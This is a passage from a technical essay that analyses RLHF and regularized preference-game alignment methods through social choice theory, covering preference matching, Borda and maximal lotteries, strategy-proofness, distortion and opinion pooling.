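The first condition makes the game symmetric, and the second makes losing a comparison worse than tying. Both the plain win rate and its log-odds satisfy these conditions, so the exact size of the payoffs matters little. Shi and colleagues warn that in several preference models in use, P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) may not add up to one, which can break the first condition. A KL penalty breaks the guarantee even when both conditions hold, because the anchored equilibrium gives some probability to every response that μ does, including those outside the Smith set.

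Matching is much harder. Let π\* be the policy that a developer wants to match, and let a_ij be the payoff for giving response i against response j. Shi and colleagues assume that a_ij is a constant C when i = j and otherwise a smooth function f(π\*_i/π\*_j), because comparisons reveal only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. They prove that no choice of f and C makes every possible π\* the unique equilibrium of its game.

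The proof starts from the fact that if π\* is the only equilibrium and uses every response, it must earn the same payoff against each response j:

$$\sum_i \pi^*_i a_{ij}=t\quad\text{for all } j.$$

This has to stay true when a little of the target's probability moves from one response to another, which forces f to have the form f(u) = a log u + b + c/u. With n responses, the part of the payoff that varies with j is then

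$$-a\log\pi^*_j+\big(C-b+(n-1)c\big)\,\pi^*_j.$$

For this to be equal for all j, a must be zero and C must equal b − (n − 1)c. Neither f nor C may depend on n, so c is zero as well. Every payoff is then the same, so every policy is an equilibrium, which contradicts uniqueness.

A solution exists if the payoffs can depend on n, the number of possible responses. In the 70–30 example, a player would earn 1 for giving the same response as the opponent, −3/7 for giving A against B, and −7/3 for giving B against A. The 70–30 mix then earns zero against either response. This solution is strange because a player does best by copying the opponent instead of pleasing people. For text, the developer would also need to know how many responses are possible.

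The theorem does not cover games with a regularizer. If the payoff is the log-odds of winning and preferences fit Bradley-Terry, the payoff equals r(y) − r(y′), and the player has no control over the second term. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference, each player therefore solves the same problem as in Xiao and colleagues' entropy method, and the equilibrium matches people's choices exactly. Without the regularizer, no payoff of the kind Shi and colleagues studied can produce this match.

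The usual game, with win rates as payoffs, comes close to matching people's choices when τ = 0.25. This is because the log-odds near an even split are about four times the majority's excess over one half, and dividing the win rate by 0.25 also multiplies it by four. The table shows how often each method gives A for majorities of different sizes.

| Method | 51% prefer A | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
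| RLHF or game, no penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RLHF, uniform μ, τ = 1 | 51% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| RLHF, uniform μ, τ = 0.1 | 60% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| RLHF, μ(A) = 10%, τ = 1 | 10% | 14% | 21% | 50% |
| Game, uniform μ, τ = 0.25 | 51% | 60% | 69% | 83% |
| Game, μ(A) = 10%, τ = 0.25 | 10% | 14% | 20% | 35% |

The uniform reference matters more than the choice between RLHF and a game. A uniform reference fails on text, though, because a uniform policy produces nonsense. Using a language model as the reference prevents this, but its probabilities then also affect the policy's answer to every question on which people disagree.

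### Matching first choices

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pursue a different kind of matching, where the probability of each response follows the share of people who rank it first. Giving a randomly chosen person's favorite would do this exactly, but comparisons alone do not contain enough information to imitate it. Suppose half the population ranks X over Y over Z, and the other half has the reverse order. Every comparison is a tie, and nobody's favorite is Y. If the two halves instead rank X over Z over Y and the reverse, every comparison is still a tie, but Y is the favorite of half the people.

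Comparisons do limit the possible shares. Everyone whose favorite is y prefers it to every other response, so the share of such people cannot exceed y's lowest win rate, u(y). Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to u(y). With two responses, this matches the shares exactly, giving 70% and 30% in the running example. In the three-way tie, every u is one half, so each response gets a probability of one third. If half the people rank a response first, that probability is only two-thirds of its share.

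No method based on comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of every share in all populations, where M is the number of responses. This limit is two-thirds for three responses, as in the tie, and close to zero for the enormous number of possible texts. But the guarantee can be much better in a particular population, and a developer can calculate a lower bound from the comparisons.

The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group with a population share w cannot raise the probability of its favorite above (1 + w)/2, so a group of 30% can raise it to at most 65%. The unpenalized versions of RLHF and NLHF have no comparable limit.

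Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, a method that always produces the Condorcet winner never produces the response the other 49% prefer. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability toward responses with a high u(y). At the setting's extreme, the method always produces the Condorcet winner if there is one.

An experiment tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Unpenalized RLHF and NLHF beat a uniform random choice in about 78% and 77% of comparisons, respectively, but gave no probability to at least one film that some people ranked first. The fully proportional version won only 60% of comparisons, but it gave every film a probability at least 0.49 times the share of people who ranked it first.

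Results on the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were less clear. Kim and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. On simulated preferences about colors, the worst-served color got 9% of its share, compared with almost nothing under DPO, but the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. On preferences about writing style, the worst-served group got 50% of its share, compared with 38% under DPO, with almost no loss in win rate. GPT-4.1 supplied the style comparisons and classified the responses, so these results are stronger evidence that the method can run on a language model than that it represents people.

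Xiao and colleagues (2025) propose a similar target for preferences that do not fit Bradley-Terry. They divide people into groups whose preferences do fit, find the matching distribution for each group, and average these by group size. They state that the result does not depend on the grouping. The three-way tie seems to be a counterexample if only the pairwise comparisons have to fit. If the people who rank X, Y, Z and those with the reverse order form one group, the three responses have equal rewards and get a third each. If they form two groups, X and Z get half each and Y gets nothing. If the model has to fit each group's full rankings, each response always gets its share of first choices, however people are grouped. Xiao and colleagues suggest those shares as a practical estimate, but collecting them means asking annotators for more than isolated comparisons.

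### Should a policy match preferences at all?

If 30% of annotators prefer a wrong answer to an arithmetic question, a matching policy gives that answer 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues (2024) anticipated this objection and require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste.

The reply is reasonable, but it requires someone to separate the prompts where people differ in taste from those where some people are mistaken. The comparisons don't show which is which, because a 70–30 split looks the same in both cases. The experiments did not separate them either. The prompts that Xiao and colleagues print include a factual question about which film won the Academy Award for Best Picture in 1955.

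Even on questions of taste, a random mix serves people less well than always giving A, as in the earlier welfare example. When 70% of people prefer A, giving A 70% of the time provides people with the response they prefer only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if the policy always gives A. The case for matching must therefore rest on something other than how often users get what they want, such as fairness to the other 30% or the effect of millions of people receiving the same opinion.

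Xiao and colleagues also argue that decision-makers need to know how opinion divides. In their example, a restaurant chain is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and a 90–10 split among customers would mean something very different from a 20–80 split. But the chain would learn little from a policy that recommends each dish in proportion to its support, unless it asked many times. A single response reporting the split would be more useful, and the policy could give that response every time.

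## Does anchoring make the collective choice fairer or more beneficial?

A policy that doesn't match people's choices might still come from a fair procedure, or leave people better off on average. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, has tests for both. We can apply them to a training method by treating it as a voting rule, with responses as candidates and annotators as voters.

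### Two voting rules

The result that RLHF ranks responses by their Borda score has a short proof. When the reward model fits the comparisons as well as it can, a small change in the reward of y cannot improve the fit. As Halpern and colleagues show, this requires

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\sum_z \rho(z)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}},$$

where ρ(z) is the share of z in the comparison pool. The left-hand side is y's actual average win rate against the pool, and the right-hand side is the win rate that the fitted rewards predict. The prediction rises with r(y) and depends on y in no other way, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

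NLHF without a penalty computes a maximal lottery. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), among other works, notes both equivalences. The two rules can disagree even without a majority cycle. Suppose people rank a direct answer, a balanced answer and a vague answer to the same question as follows.

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | direct | balanced | vague |
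| 40% | balanced | vague | direct |
| 5% | direct | vague | balanced |
| 5% | vague | direct | balanced |

The direct answer beats the balanced one by 60 to 40 and the vague one by 55 to 45, so it is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery always gives it. But the balanced answer beats the vague one by 90 to 10. If the pool contains the three answers equally often, and a response counts as tying with itself, the Borda scores are 0.60 for balanced, 0.55 for direct and 0.35 for vague. RLHF without a penalty therefore always gives the balanced answer.

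It is debatable which result is fairer. Forty percent of people rank the direct answer last, compared with only ten percent for the balanced one. Halpern and colleagues say Borda favors broadly acceptable options, and mention the old complaint that this helps bland candidates against distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists a related failure, in which the rule underweights an intense majority because another option is many people's second choice.

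How developers prepare the labels can change the rule. If they replace the split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward, the fitted reward ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule in voting theory. The direct answer wins both of its contests, so it now comes first.

Something similar happens if only one person judges each pair. Xiao and colleagues (2025) report that reward modeling violates nearly all the basic axioms of social choice, including Condorcet consistency, which requires that a Condorcet winner always win. But *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits the same paper with a proof that RLHF satisfies Condorcet consistency when a single evaluator labels each comparison. The two results are compatible because the "majority" on each pair is then that evaluator's preference.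 A response that won all its recorded comparisons comes first, but there is a 40% chance that the one person who compared the direct and balanced answers preferred the balanced one.

A KL penalty doesn't make RLHF Condorcet consistent. Halpern and colleagues point out that training multiplies each response's probability by a factor, π(y)/μ(y), that follows the same Borda ranking. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, RLHF gives the balanced answer 90% of the time and the direct answer 10%.

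In the anchored equilibrium, that factor depends on P(y ≻ π_τ), y's win rate against the policy itself. This is also a Borda score, but the comparison pool is the policy's own responses. Solving the formula numerically, again with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, yields a policy that gives the direct answer 59% of the time, the balanced one 32% and the vague one 9%. The balanced answer gains little from its high win rate against the vague one because the policy seldom gives a vague answer.

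### Copies in the pool and copies in the reference

Borda's dependence on the pool becomes a practical problem when many candidates are versions of the same answer. Models produce many paraphrases, and how many reach the annotators depends on sampling and filtering.

In the example, the direct answer has a higher Borda score than the balanced answer as long as vague answers make up less than 22% of the pool. Suppose they make up a tenth of it, and the other two answers share the rest equally. RLHF with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1 then gives the direct answer about nine times in ten. If the developer adds paraphrases of the vague answer until vague answers make up a third of the pool, the policy gives the balanced answer about nine times in ten. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and the policy almost never gives a vague answer in either.

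Regularizing the reward model does not solve the problem. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) studies a regularizer in the reward fit, separate from the KL penalty on the policy, and finds that the fitted rewards still rank responses by average win rate.

The maximal lottery is immune to exact copies, but the anchored equilibrium is immune only if the copies leave the reference model's total probability for each answer unchanged. Suppose 70% of the population prefer A to B, and μ is uniform over a list of texts. With one text for each answer and τ = 0.1, the policy gives A 88% of the time. If the list instead contains nine wordings of B and one of A, the reference model gives A 10% of the time and the policy gives it 45% of the time. Anchoring thus brings back a weakness that the unanchored game avoids. Only copies that μ produces matter here, whereas in RLHF copies in the comparison pool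 also matter.

### What regularization does to the axioms

Research that treats alignment as voting has often left out the penalty. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), for example, presents a simplified RLHF objective "ignoring regularization". *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (Korkmaz, 2026; also circulated as *The axiomatic value of regularization in AI alignment from human preferences*) studies what changes when the penalty is included. Korkmaz proves that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner. Borda still violates key axioms with regularization. Korkmaz concludes that there is a principled case for preferring practical algorithms based on the von Neumann winner to the standard RLHF objective.

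Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, summarize four of Korkmaz's results for the equilibrium with a KL penalty: it satisfies population consistency and independence of irrelevant alternatives, is approximately strategy-proof, and is Pareto optimal in a regularized sense. Voting theory has more than one version of each axiom, and the formula for the anchored equilibrium shows which versions can hold and how much protection they give.

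Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the collective choice between two options to depend only on people's preferences between those two. For policies, this means that the contest between π and π′ should depend only on responses that at least one of them can give. The penalized payoff meets this condition because removing any other response and rescaling μ to sum to one changes the KL divergences of π and π′ from μ by the same amount, so the change cancels. With a squared distance instead, it would not cancel, and removing a response that neither policy uses could change which of them wins. Ma and colleagues warn in general terms that these guarantees depend on the regularizer.

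A more demanding version requires the odds between two responses to stay the same whatever other responses exist. The anchored equilibrium fails this test. In the earlier majority cycle, with μ giving X 80% of the time and τ = 0.1, the policy gives X 9.4 times as often as Y. Without Z, it would give X 42 times as often. The penalty still reduces the effect of removing Z, which would otherwise take the policy from equal shares of X and Y to X every time.

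Population consistency requires that a policy that is the equilibrium for each of two groups also be the equilibrium for the two groups combined. The anchored equilibrium has this property as long as μ and τ stay the same. The combined win rates are weighted averages of the groups' win rates, so if π_τ satisfies the equilibrium equations for each group, it also satisfies their weighted average, which gives the equations for the combined population. Ma and colleagues note that the maximal lottery already has this property, so the penalty does not add it.

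The penalty makes the axiom less useful, because the groups rarely have the same equilibrium policy. Suppose 60% of one group and 90% of another prefer A to B. Without a penalty, each group's equilibrium always gives A, so the axiom applies and the combined population gets A too. With μ(A) = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the first group's equilibrium gives A 23% of the time and the second group's 86%, so the axiom does not apply. With a penalty and only two responses, it applies only when exactly the same share of each group prefers A.

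The usual form of Pareto optimality forbids a policy from giving B if everyone prefers A and A is available. The anchored equilibrium violates this because it gives some probability to everything that μ gives some probability. It does satisfy a weaker version, in which each person's win rate is reduced by the penalty. No other policy can then be at least as good for every person and better for someone. If such a policy existed, its average penalized payoff against π_τ would exceed one half, and π_τ would not be an equilibrium.

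If everyone ranks y above y′, training raises the odds of y relative to y′. Anyone who prefers y′ to a third response also prefers y to it, so y has a higher win rate against the policy. But the odds may not rise enough to make y the more likely response. In the earlier example with τ = 0.3, the policy gives B 63% of the time although nobody prefers it. This outcome counts as optimal because the objective subtracts the penalty from people's win rates, although none of them asked for responses close to μ.

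### Annotators who misreport

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Borda is easy to manipulate. In the example with an equal pool, suppose that a group making up 16% of the population ranks the direct answer first and the vague one last, but pretends to prefer the vague answer to the balanced one. The balanced answer's average win rate then falls below the direct answer's, and RLHF switches to the direct answer, the group's favorite.

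*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that existing RLHF algorithms are not strategy-proof and that a single strategic labeler can cause arbitrarily large losses of social welfare. But in the worst case, any strategy-proof method does k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of labelers.

Random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen labeler, shows how such a loss can arise. Nobody has a reason to lie, since a lie could only hurt the person who tells it. But if just one of the k labelers cares much about the outcome, the method follows that person with probability only 1/k. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies strategy-proof ways of combining people's reported preferences and uses random dictatorship as its main example. It also describes a proposal by Kleine Buening and colleagues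 to take a median of maximum-likelihood estimates, which makes the learning method approximately strategy-proof.

The anchored equilibrium is approximately strategy-proof because no small group can move it far. Suppose a group with population share w changes its answers, and the equilibrium moves from π to π̃. No win rate can change by more than w. Subtracting the formulas for the two equilibria, as in the earlier proof of uniqueness, gives

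$$\tau\,[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tilde\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\|\pi)]=\sum_y\big(\pi(y)-\tilde\pi(y)\big)\,\delta(y),$$

where δ(y) is the difference that the changed answers make to y's win rate against π̃. Let d be the total probability that moves from some responses to others. The right-hand side is at most 2wd, and by a standard inequality the left-hand side is at least 4τd², so

$$d\le\frac{w}{2\tau}.$$

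Ma and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for strongly convex regularizers. At τ = 0.1, one annotator in a thousand can move at most half a percentage point of probability, and a group of 1% can move at most five points. A group of 10% could move up to 50 points, so the bound gives little protection against organized groups. Kim and colleagues limit the influence of such groups with the method described earlier, which needs no reference model.

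Without a penalty, a very small group can decide the outcome when two options are almost tied. Ma and colleagues point out that the smallest change in the majority can then switch the maximal lottery from always selecting one option to always selecting the other.

The bound does not hold for RLHF, even with a penalty, because fitted rewards can be arbitrarily large. Suppose 1,000 annotators compare A and B, the reference model gives A once in 1,000 tries, and τ = 1. If all the annotators choose A, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite and the policy always gives A. If one chooses B, the gap is log 999 and the policy gives A half the time. Limiting the size of rewards would reduce this effect.

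In the preference game at τ = 0.25, which treats narrow majorities about as RLHF does at τ = 1, the same annotator can shift the policy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The policy is hard to manipulate largely because it responds so little to anyone's preferences, giving A less than 1% of the time even when all 1,000 annotators prefer it.

The same doubt applies to the other axioms on the list. A policy that ignored all the comparisons and copied μ would be perfectly strategy-proof and population consistent, and it would satisfy the demanding version of independence that the anchored equilibrium fails. When everyone prefers A to B, it fails even the regularized version of Pareto optimality, but only narrowly if τ is large. With μ(A) = 0.1 and τ = 1, the best alternative has a win rate of just 51.3% against it after the penalty, and the margin shrinks as τ grows. These four axioms therefore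 do little to distinguish a good way of combining preferences from not combining them at all.

### What the penalty takes away

A constant policy would fail both Condorcet consistency and neutrality. The maximal lottery satisfies Condorcet consistency, but the anchored equilibrium violates it for any positive τ. A Condorcet winner still gets more probability as τ falls, but when τ is above the threshold described earlier, the winner may not even be the most common response. The penalty also removes the guarantee that the policy stays within the Smith set.

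Neutrality requires a voting rule to treat the candidates alike, so if everyone's opinions of A and B were swapped, the probabilities of A and B should swap too. Without a penalty, the game satisfies neutrality, and so does RLHF if its comparison pool treats A and B alike. With a penalty, both violate neutrality unless μ gives A and B the same probability.

Human institutions also break neutrality, often on purpose. Many constitutions require a two-thirds majority for an amendment, which favors the existing text. Similarly, under the anchored policy with μ(A) = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, A needs a 72% majority to become the more common answer. But a constitution's threshold is fixed in advance and applies to every amendment, while the anchored policy's threshold depends on how often the reference model happened to give each answer. With μ(A) = 0.001 and the same τ, even unanimous support for A would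 not be enough.

The anchored equilibrium preserves anonymity, the equal treatment of voters. Only the average P enters the formula, so exchanging two people's opinions changes nothing. Treating voters equally doesn't guarantee treating answers equally, though, and the penalty can affect people through the answers they favor. When a 70% majority prefers A and the policy mostly gives B, the people who prefer B have needed fewer votes to get their answer, even though every vote counted equally.

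### Measuring welfare by distortion

A rule can satisfy appealing axioms and still leave people badly off, because comparisons do not directly show how much anyone cares. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss as a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 3 means that average utility could be as low as a third of the best achievable.

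In their model, each person values each response between 0 and 1. When comparing x and y, a person chooses x with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))}},$$

where u is that person's own utility. This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to individuals, who may have completely different tastes. The number β describes how closely people's choices follow their utilities and has nothing to do with the strength of the penalty.

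Noise in the choices is useful here because people who care little about a difference choose less consistently than people who care a lot. If everyone always chose the response they liked better, comparisons would not show how strongly they preferred it. Gölz and colleagues recall that the Borda rule has infinite distortion in the classical theory, which assumes such noiseless choices.

Even with the noise, some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β = 5 and a fifth of the population values response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses a, but the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time, so every comparison is almost exactly even. The average utility of a is 0.20 and that of any other response is 0.08, but it is impossible to tell from the comparisons which response is a.

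Gölz and colleagues use a population of this kind to prove that, if each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

NLHF without a penalty achieves exactly this value. The proof uses the shape of the choice curve, which is steepest when two utilities are equal and flattens as they move apart. It follows that for any two policies,

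$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{4}\,U(\pi)-\Big(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}-\frac12\Big)U(\pi'),$$

where U is average utility. Now let π be the maximal lottery and π′ the policy with the highest average utility. No policy beats the maximal lottery, so the left-hand side is at least zero. The right-hand side must then be at least zero too, and rearranging it gives the bound.

RLHF does worse than NLHF. Without a penalty, its distortion is at most the square of NLHF's, and for large β it is at least about β, which is about twice NLHF's. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model.

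| β | How often people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

### Welfare with a limit on distance

Gölz and colleagues then require the policy to stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model. NLHF keeps the same distortion for every reference model and every KL limit, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

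For example, suppose β = 10 and there are three responses, a, b and c. One person in a thousand values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, so the average value of a is about 100 times that of b. If c makes up 99.9% of the comparison pool, nearly all the data on a and b come from comparisons with c. Both nearly always lose, but b wins slightly more often (0.10% against 0.06%) because its few supporters almost always choose it. The fitted reward is therefore higher for b than for a.

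This would do no harm if the policy could give c. But suppose the reference model gives a and b equally often, and c so rarely that the limit prevents the policy from giving it. RLHF then selects b over a, even though people choose a in 73% of direct comparisons between the two, because such comparisons are too rare in the data to affect the reward much. NLHF would use the 73% and select a.

The reward model would be wrong about two poor responses even without the limit, but the mistake would not matter because c has the highest reward. The limit forces the policy to act on the mistake. The result is even worse if the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently from the pool, because RLHF's distortion can then be unbounded for a given β.

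*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model. The paper studies RLHF with reward clipping, which limits the size of the fitted rewards. In a representative case, the distortion is proportional to βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. In the example, B is very large because c fills the comparison pool and is almost absent from the reference. When the two distributions are the same, RLHF's distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

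Gölz and colleagues had left this case open, so the reply completes their result more than it contradicts it. The difference between RLHF and NLHF then depends on how the data is collected. A developer who collects comparisons on the reference model's responses avoids the exponential loss, but one who uses a public dataset of other models' responses may not. NLHF's guarantee holds in both cases if there are enough comparisons of every pair to estimate the win rates.

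### Compared with which policies?

Developers normally penalize distance from μ rather than setting a fixed limit on it, but Gölz and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent. A policy that is optimal with the penalty is also optimal under a limit equal to its own distance from μ. The anchored equilibrium is therefore guaranteed to deliver at least a fixed fraction of the average utility that any policy no farther from μ could deliver, about 40% at β = 5.

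Gölz and colleagues chose this benchmark to compare methods on equal terms, and it suits that purpose. It also makes sense if policies far from μ are unsafe or if nobody can judge them reliably. But it cannot show whether staying close to μ is good for people, because it excludes the policies farther from μ that are needed for comparison.

Suppose everyone values A at 1 and B at 0, choices are almost free of noise, and μ(A) = 0.1. At τ = 0.3, the anchored policy chooses A 37% of the time, so average utility is 0.37. No policy equally close to μ chooses A more often, so the distortion under the restricted benchmark is 1, the best possible score. Yet always choosing A would provide 2.7 times as much utility. If μ(A) were one in a million, the anchored policy at τ = 0.1 would achieve about 1/6,700 of the possible utility and still have a distortion of 1 under this benchmark.

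The proof doesn't require a good reference model either, so the bound would hold even if that model answered every question with nonsense. Gölz and colleagues point out that the proof needs only a closed, convex set of permitted policies, so the same bound holds for other measures of distance.

The reference model μ is itself one of the permitted policies, so the guarantee ensures a fraction of its average utility, but not an improvement over it. As shown earlier, people prefer the anchored equilibrium to μ on average, but a small gain for many can come with a large loss for a few. The table uses the earlier 70–30 population with μ(A) = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, and assumes that people almost always choose what they prefer. Some people value their preferred answer at 1, and the others value theirs at 0.1.

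| Who cares strongly | Average utility of reference model | Anchored equilibrium | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30% who prefer B | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| The 70% who prefer A | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

If the minority cares more, training on preferences lowers average utility, and the penalty limits the loss. If the majority cares more, the penalty prevents more than half of the possible gain. The comparisons are almost identical in the two cases, and so is the trained policy. The penalty helps in the first case only because this reference model favors B. If the reference model favored A, the penalty would hardly protect the minority.

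## Is the result a compromise, and with whom?

In the last example, the penalty protected a minority, and this protection looks like a compromise between the reference model and the people who compared responses. If it is one, the policy should, for example, preserve whatever the two sides already agree on.

### What a compromise between distributions looks like

Statisticians have long studied how to combine several experts' probabilities into one distribution, a problem known as opinion pooling. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed the early work. One standard method is the logarithmic pool. It takes distributions p₁, …, pₙ, gives each a positive weight wᵢ so that the weights sum to one, and forms

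$$\bar p(y)\;\propto\;\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

The pool is a weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. With two responses, the pool's log-odds are the weighted average of the experts' log-odds, so the pooled probability of each response lies between the experts' lowest and highest probabilities for it.

The logarithmic pool is also the policy with the smallest weighted KL divergence from the experts. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives this from the identity

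$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_i)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\bar p)-\log\sum_y\prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

The last term does not depend on π, and the divergence from the pool is zero only when π is the pool.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) discusses two axioms that the logarithmic pool satisfies. Unanimity preservation requires that if all the experts have the same distribution, the group adopts it. External Bayesianity requires that when all the experts receive the same new information, updating before pooling gives the same result as pooling before updating. According to *Combining probability distributions* (De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2015), earlier work showed that no other rule is externally Bayesian. But Dietrich and List note that a wider family of rules, whose weights vary with the opinions, also qualifies unless we add some technical axioms.

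### RLHF counts agreement twice

To compare RLHF with a pool, we have to express people's preferences as a distribution. The Plackett-Luce choice shares from the discussion of preference matching will do, so let p(y) be proportional to exp(r(y)). The RLHF policy is then

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\mu(y)\,p(y)^{1/\tau}.$$

This has the form of a logarithmic pool, with a weight of 1 on the reference model and 1/τ on people. But the weights sum to 1 + 1/τ, which is always more than 1.

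Suppose 70% of people choose A, the reference model also gives A 70% of the time, and τ = 1. Any true pool returns 70%. RLHF multiplies the two odds, each 7 to 3, to get 49 to 9, or 84%. Because people and the reference model both favor A, the result is higher than either. The table compares RLHF with true pools that have the same relative weights.

| People choosing A | Reference gives A | Pool, equal weights | RLHF, τ = 1 | Pool, 80% weight on people | RLHF, τ = 0.25 |
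|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 84% | 70% | 99% |
| 70% | 10% | 34% | 21% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% | 50% | 38% | 7% |
| 50% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 61% | 90% |

At τ = 0.25, the RLHF policy falls outside the range between people's choices and the reference model in each of the first three rows. In the third row, people choose A 30% of the time and the reference model produces it 70% of the time, but the policy produces it only 7% of the time.

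Shared information has a similar effect. Suppose a factual correction should double the odds of A for both the annotators and the reference model. A true pool would also double its odds of A, but RLHF multiplies them by 4 at τ = 1 and by 32 at τ = 0.25, because the correction enters through both factors.

It is easy to find what is missing from the RLHF objective. A developer who wanted a true pool would minimize w KL(π‖p) + (1 − w) KL(π‖μ), where w is the weight on people. Since log p(y) is r(y) plus a constant, KL(π‖p) equals a constant minus the average reward minus the entropy of π, written H(π). Dividing by w and setting τ = (1 − w)/w turns the problem into maximizing

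$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+H(\pi)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

This is the RLHF objective plus an entropy bonus with a weight of one, the same bonus that Xiao and colleagues derived for preference matching. Without the bonus, the objective rewards responses that people rate highly. A compromise would also have to resemble the spread of people's choices.

The anchored equilibrium of the preference game has the same problem. If the reference model gives A 70% of the time and A is preferred 70% of the time, the equilibrium at τ = 0.25 gives A 84% of the time, which is more than either. The equilibrium is also not a logarithmic pool of the reference model and the maximal lottery, because any such pool would give Y and Z equally often in the earlier majority cycle, and the equilibrium does not.

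All these figures treat A and B as single texts. Suppose instead that A has two wordings, which people like equally (35% each), while the reference model produces one 69% of the time and the other 1%. A's total is still 70% on both sides. But because the two sides divide that total differently between the wordings, the equal-weight logarithmic pool gives A only 65%. RLHF at τ = 1 gives it 73% instead of 84%. A linear pool, which is an ordinary weighted average, would keep A at 70%. Dietrich and List report that with more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools preserve unanimity and make the probability of any event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. They think linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of finding the truth. Fairness seems the more relevant standard for a compromise over opinions, and RLHF is further from a linear pool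 than from a logarithmic one.

### When is it right to multiply?

In some situations 84% would be the correct answer. Dietrich and List describe a panel of climate experts who each assign the same event a 90% probability, based on different private evidence. The group then has more evidence than any member and should be more than 90% confident. According to Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, for multiplying odds to be correct when the prior is even, both reports must be calibrated probabilities, start from that prior and rest on evidence that is independent given the true answer. If both reports repeat the same evidence, the equal-weight logarithmic pool is correct instead.

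RLHF meets these conditions poorly. When the choice between A and B is a matter of taste, the 70% is a share of people, not a degree of confidence, so the reference model has nothing to confirm. When it is a matter of fact, the two sources are rarely independent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote one set of instructions, which the hired labelers followed both when writing demonstrations and when choosing between outputs. The demonstrations shaped the reference model and the choices shaped the reward, so a preference in the instructions would have entered the final policy through both.

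*Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2015) describes the trade-off for statistical models in general. Using weights that sum to one amounts to assuming that the sources are as redundant as possible, and it tends to produce cautious conclusions. Giving each source a weight of one treats them as independent, which can lead to overconfidence. Roche recommends learning the weights from data where possible. If the evidence partly overlaps, the answer in the example should therefore lie between 70% and 84%. RLHF gives an answer above that range for any τ below one.

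### Where people are balanced, the reference decides

The last row of the table shows a different problem. People split evenly between A and B, and the reference model gives A 90% of the time. A true pool would move from 90% toward 50%. RLHF returns 90% whatever the value of τ, because an even split has the same effect on it as no opinion.

The same thing can happen when people have strong preferences on every pair. Suppose there are ten responses and ten equal groups of people. The first group ranks them from y₁ to y₁₀, the second from y₂ to y₁₀ and then y₁, and so on around the circle. Nine in ten people then prefer each response to the next one around the circle, including y₁₀ to y₁. If developers sample the comparisons uniformly, every response has the same Borda score by symmetry. The fitted rewards therefore tie, and RLHF returns μ, as it did for the earlier three-type population.

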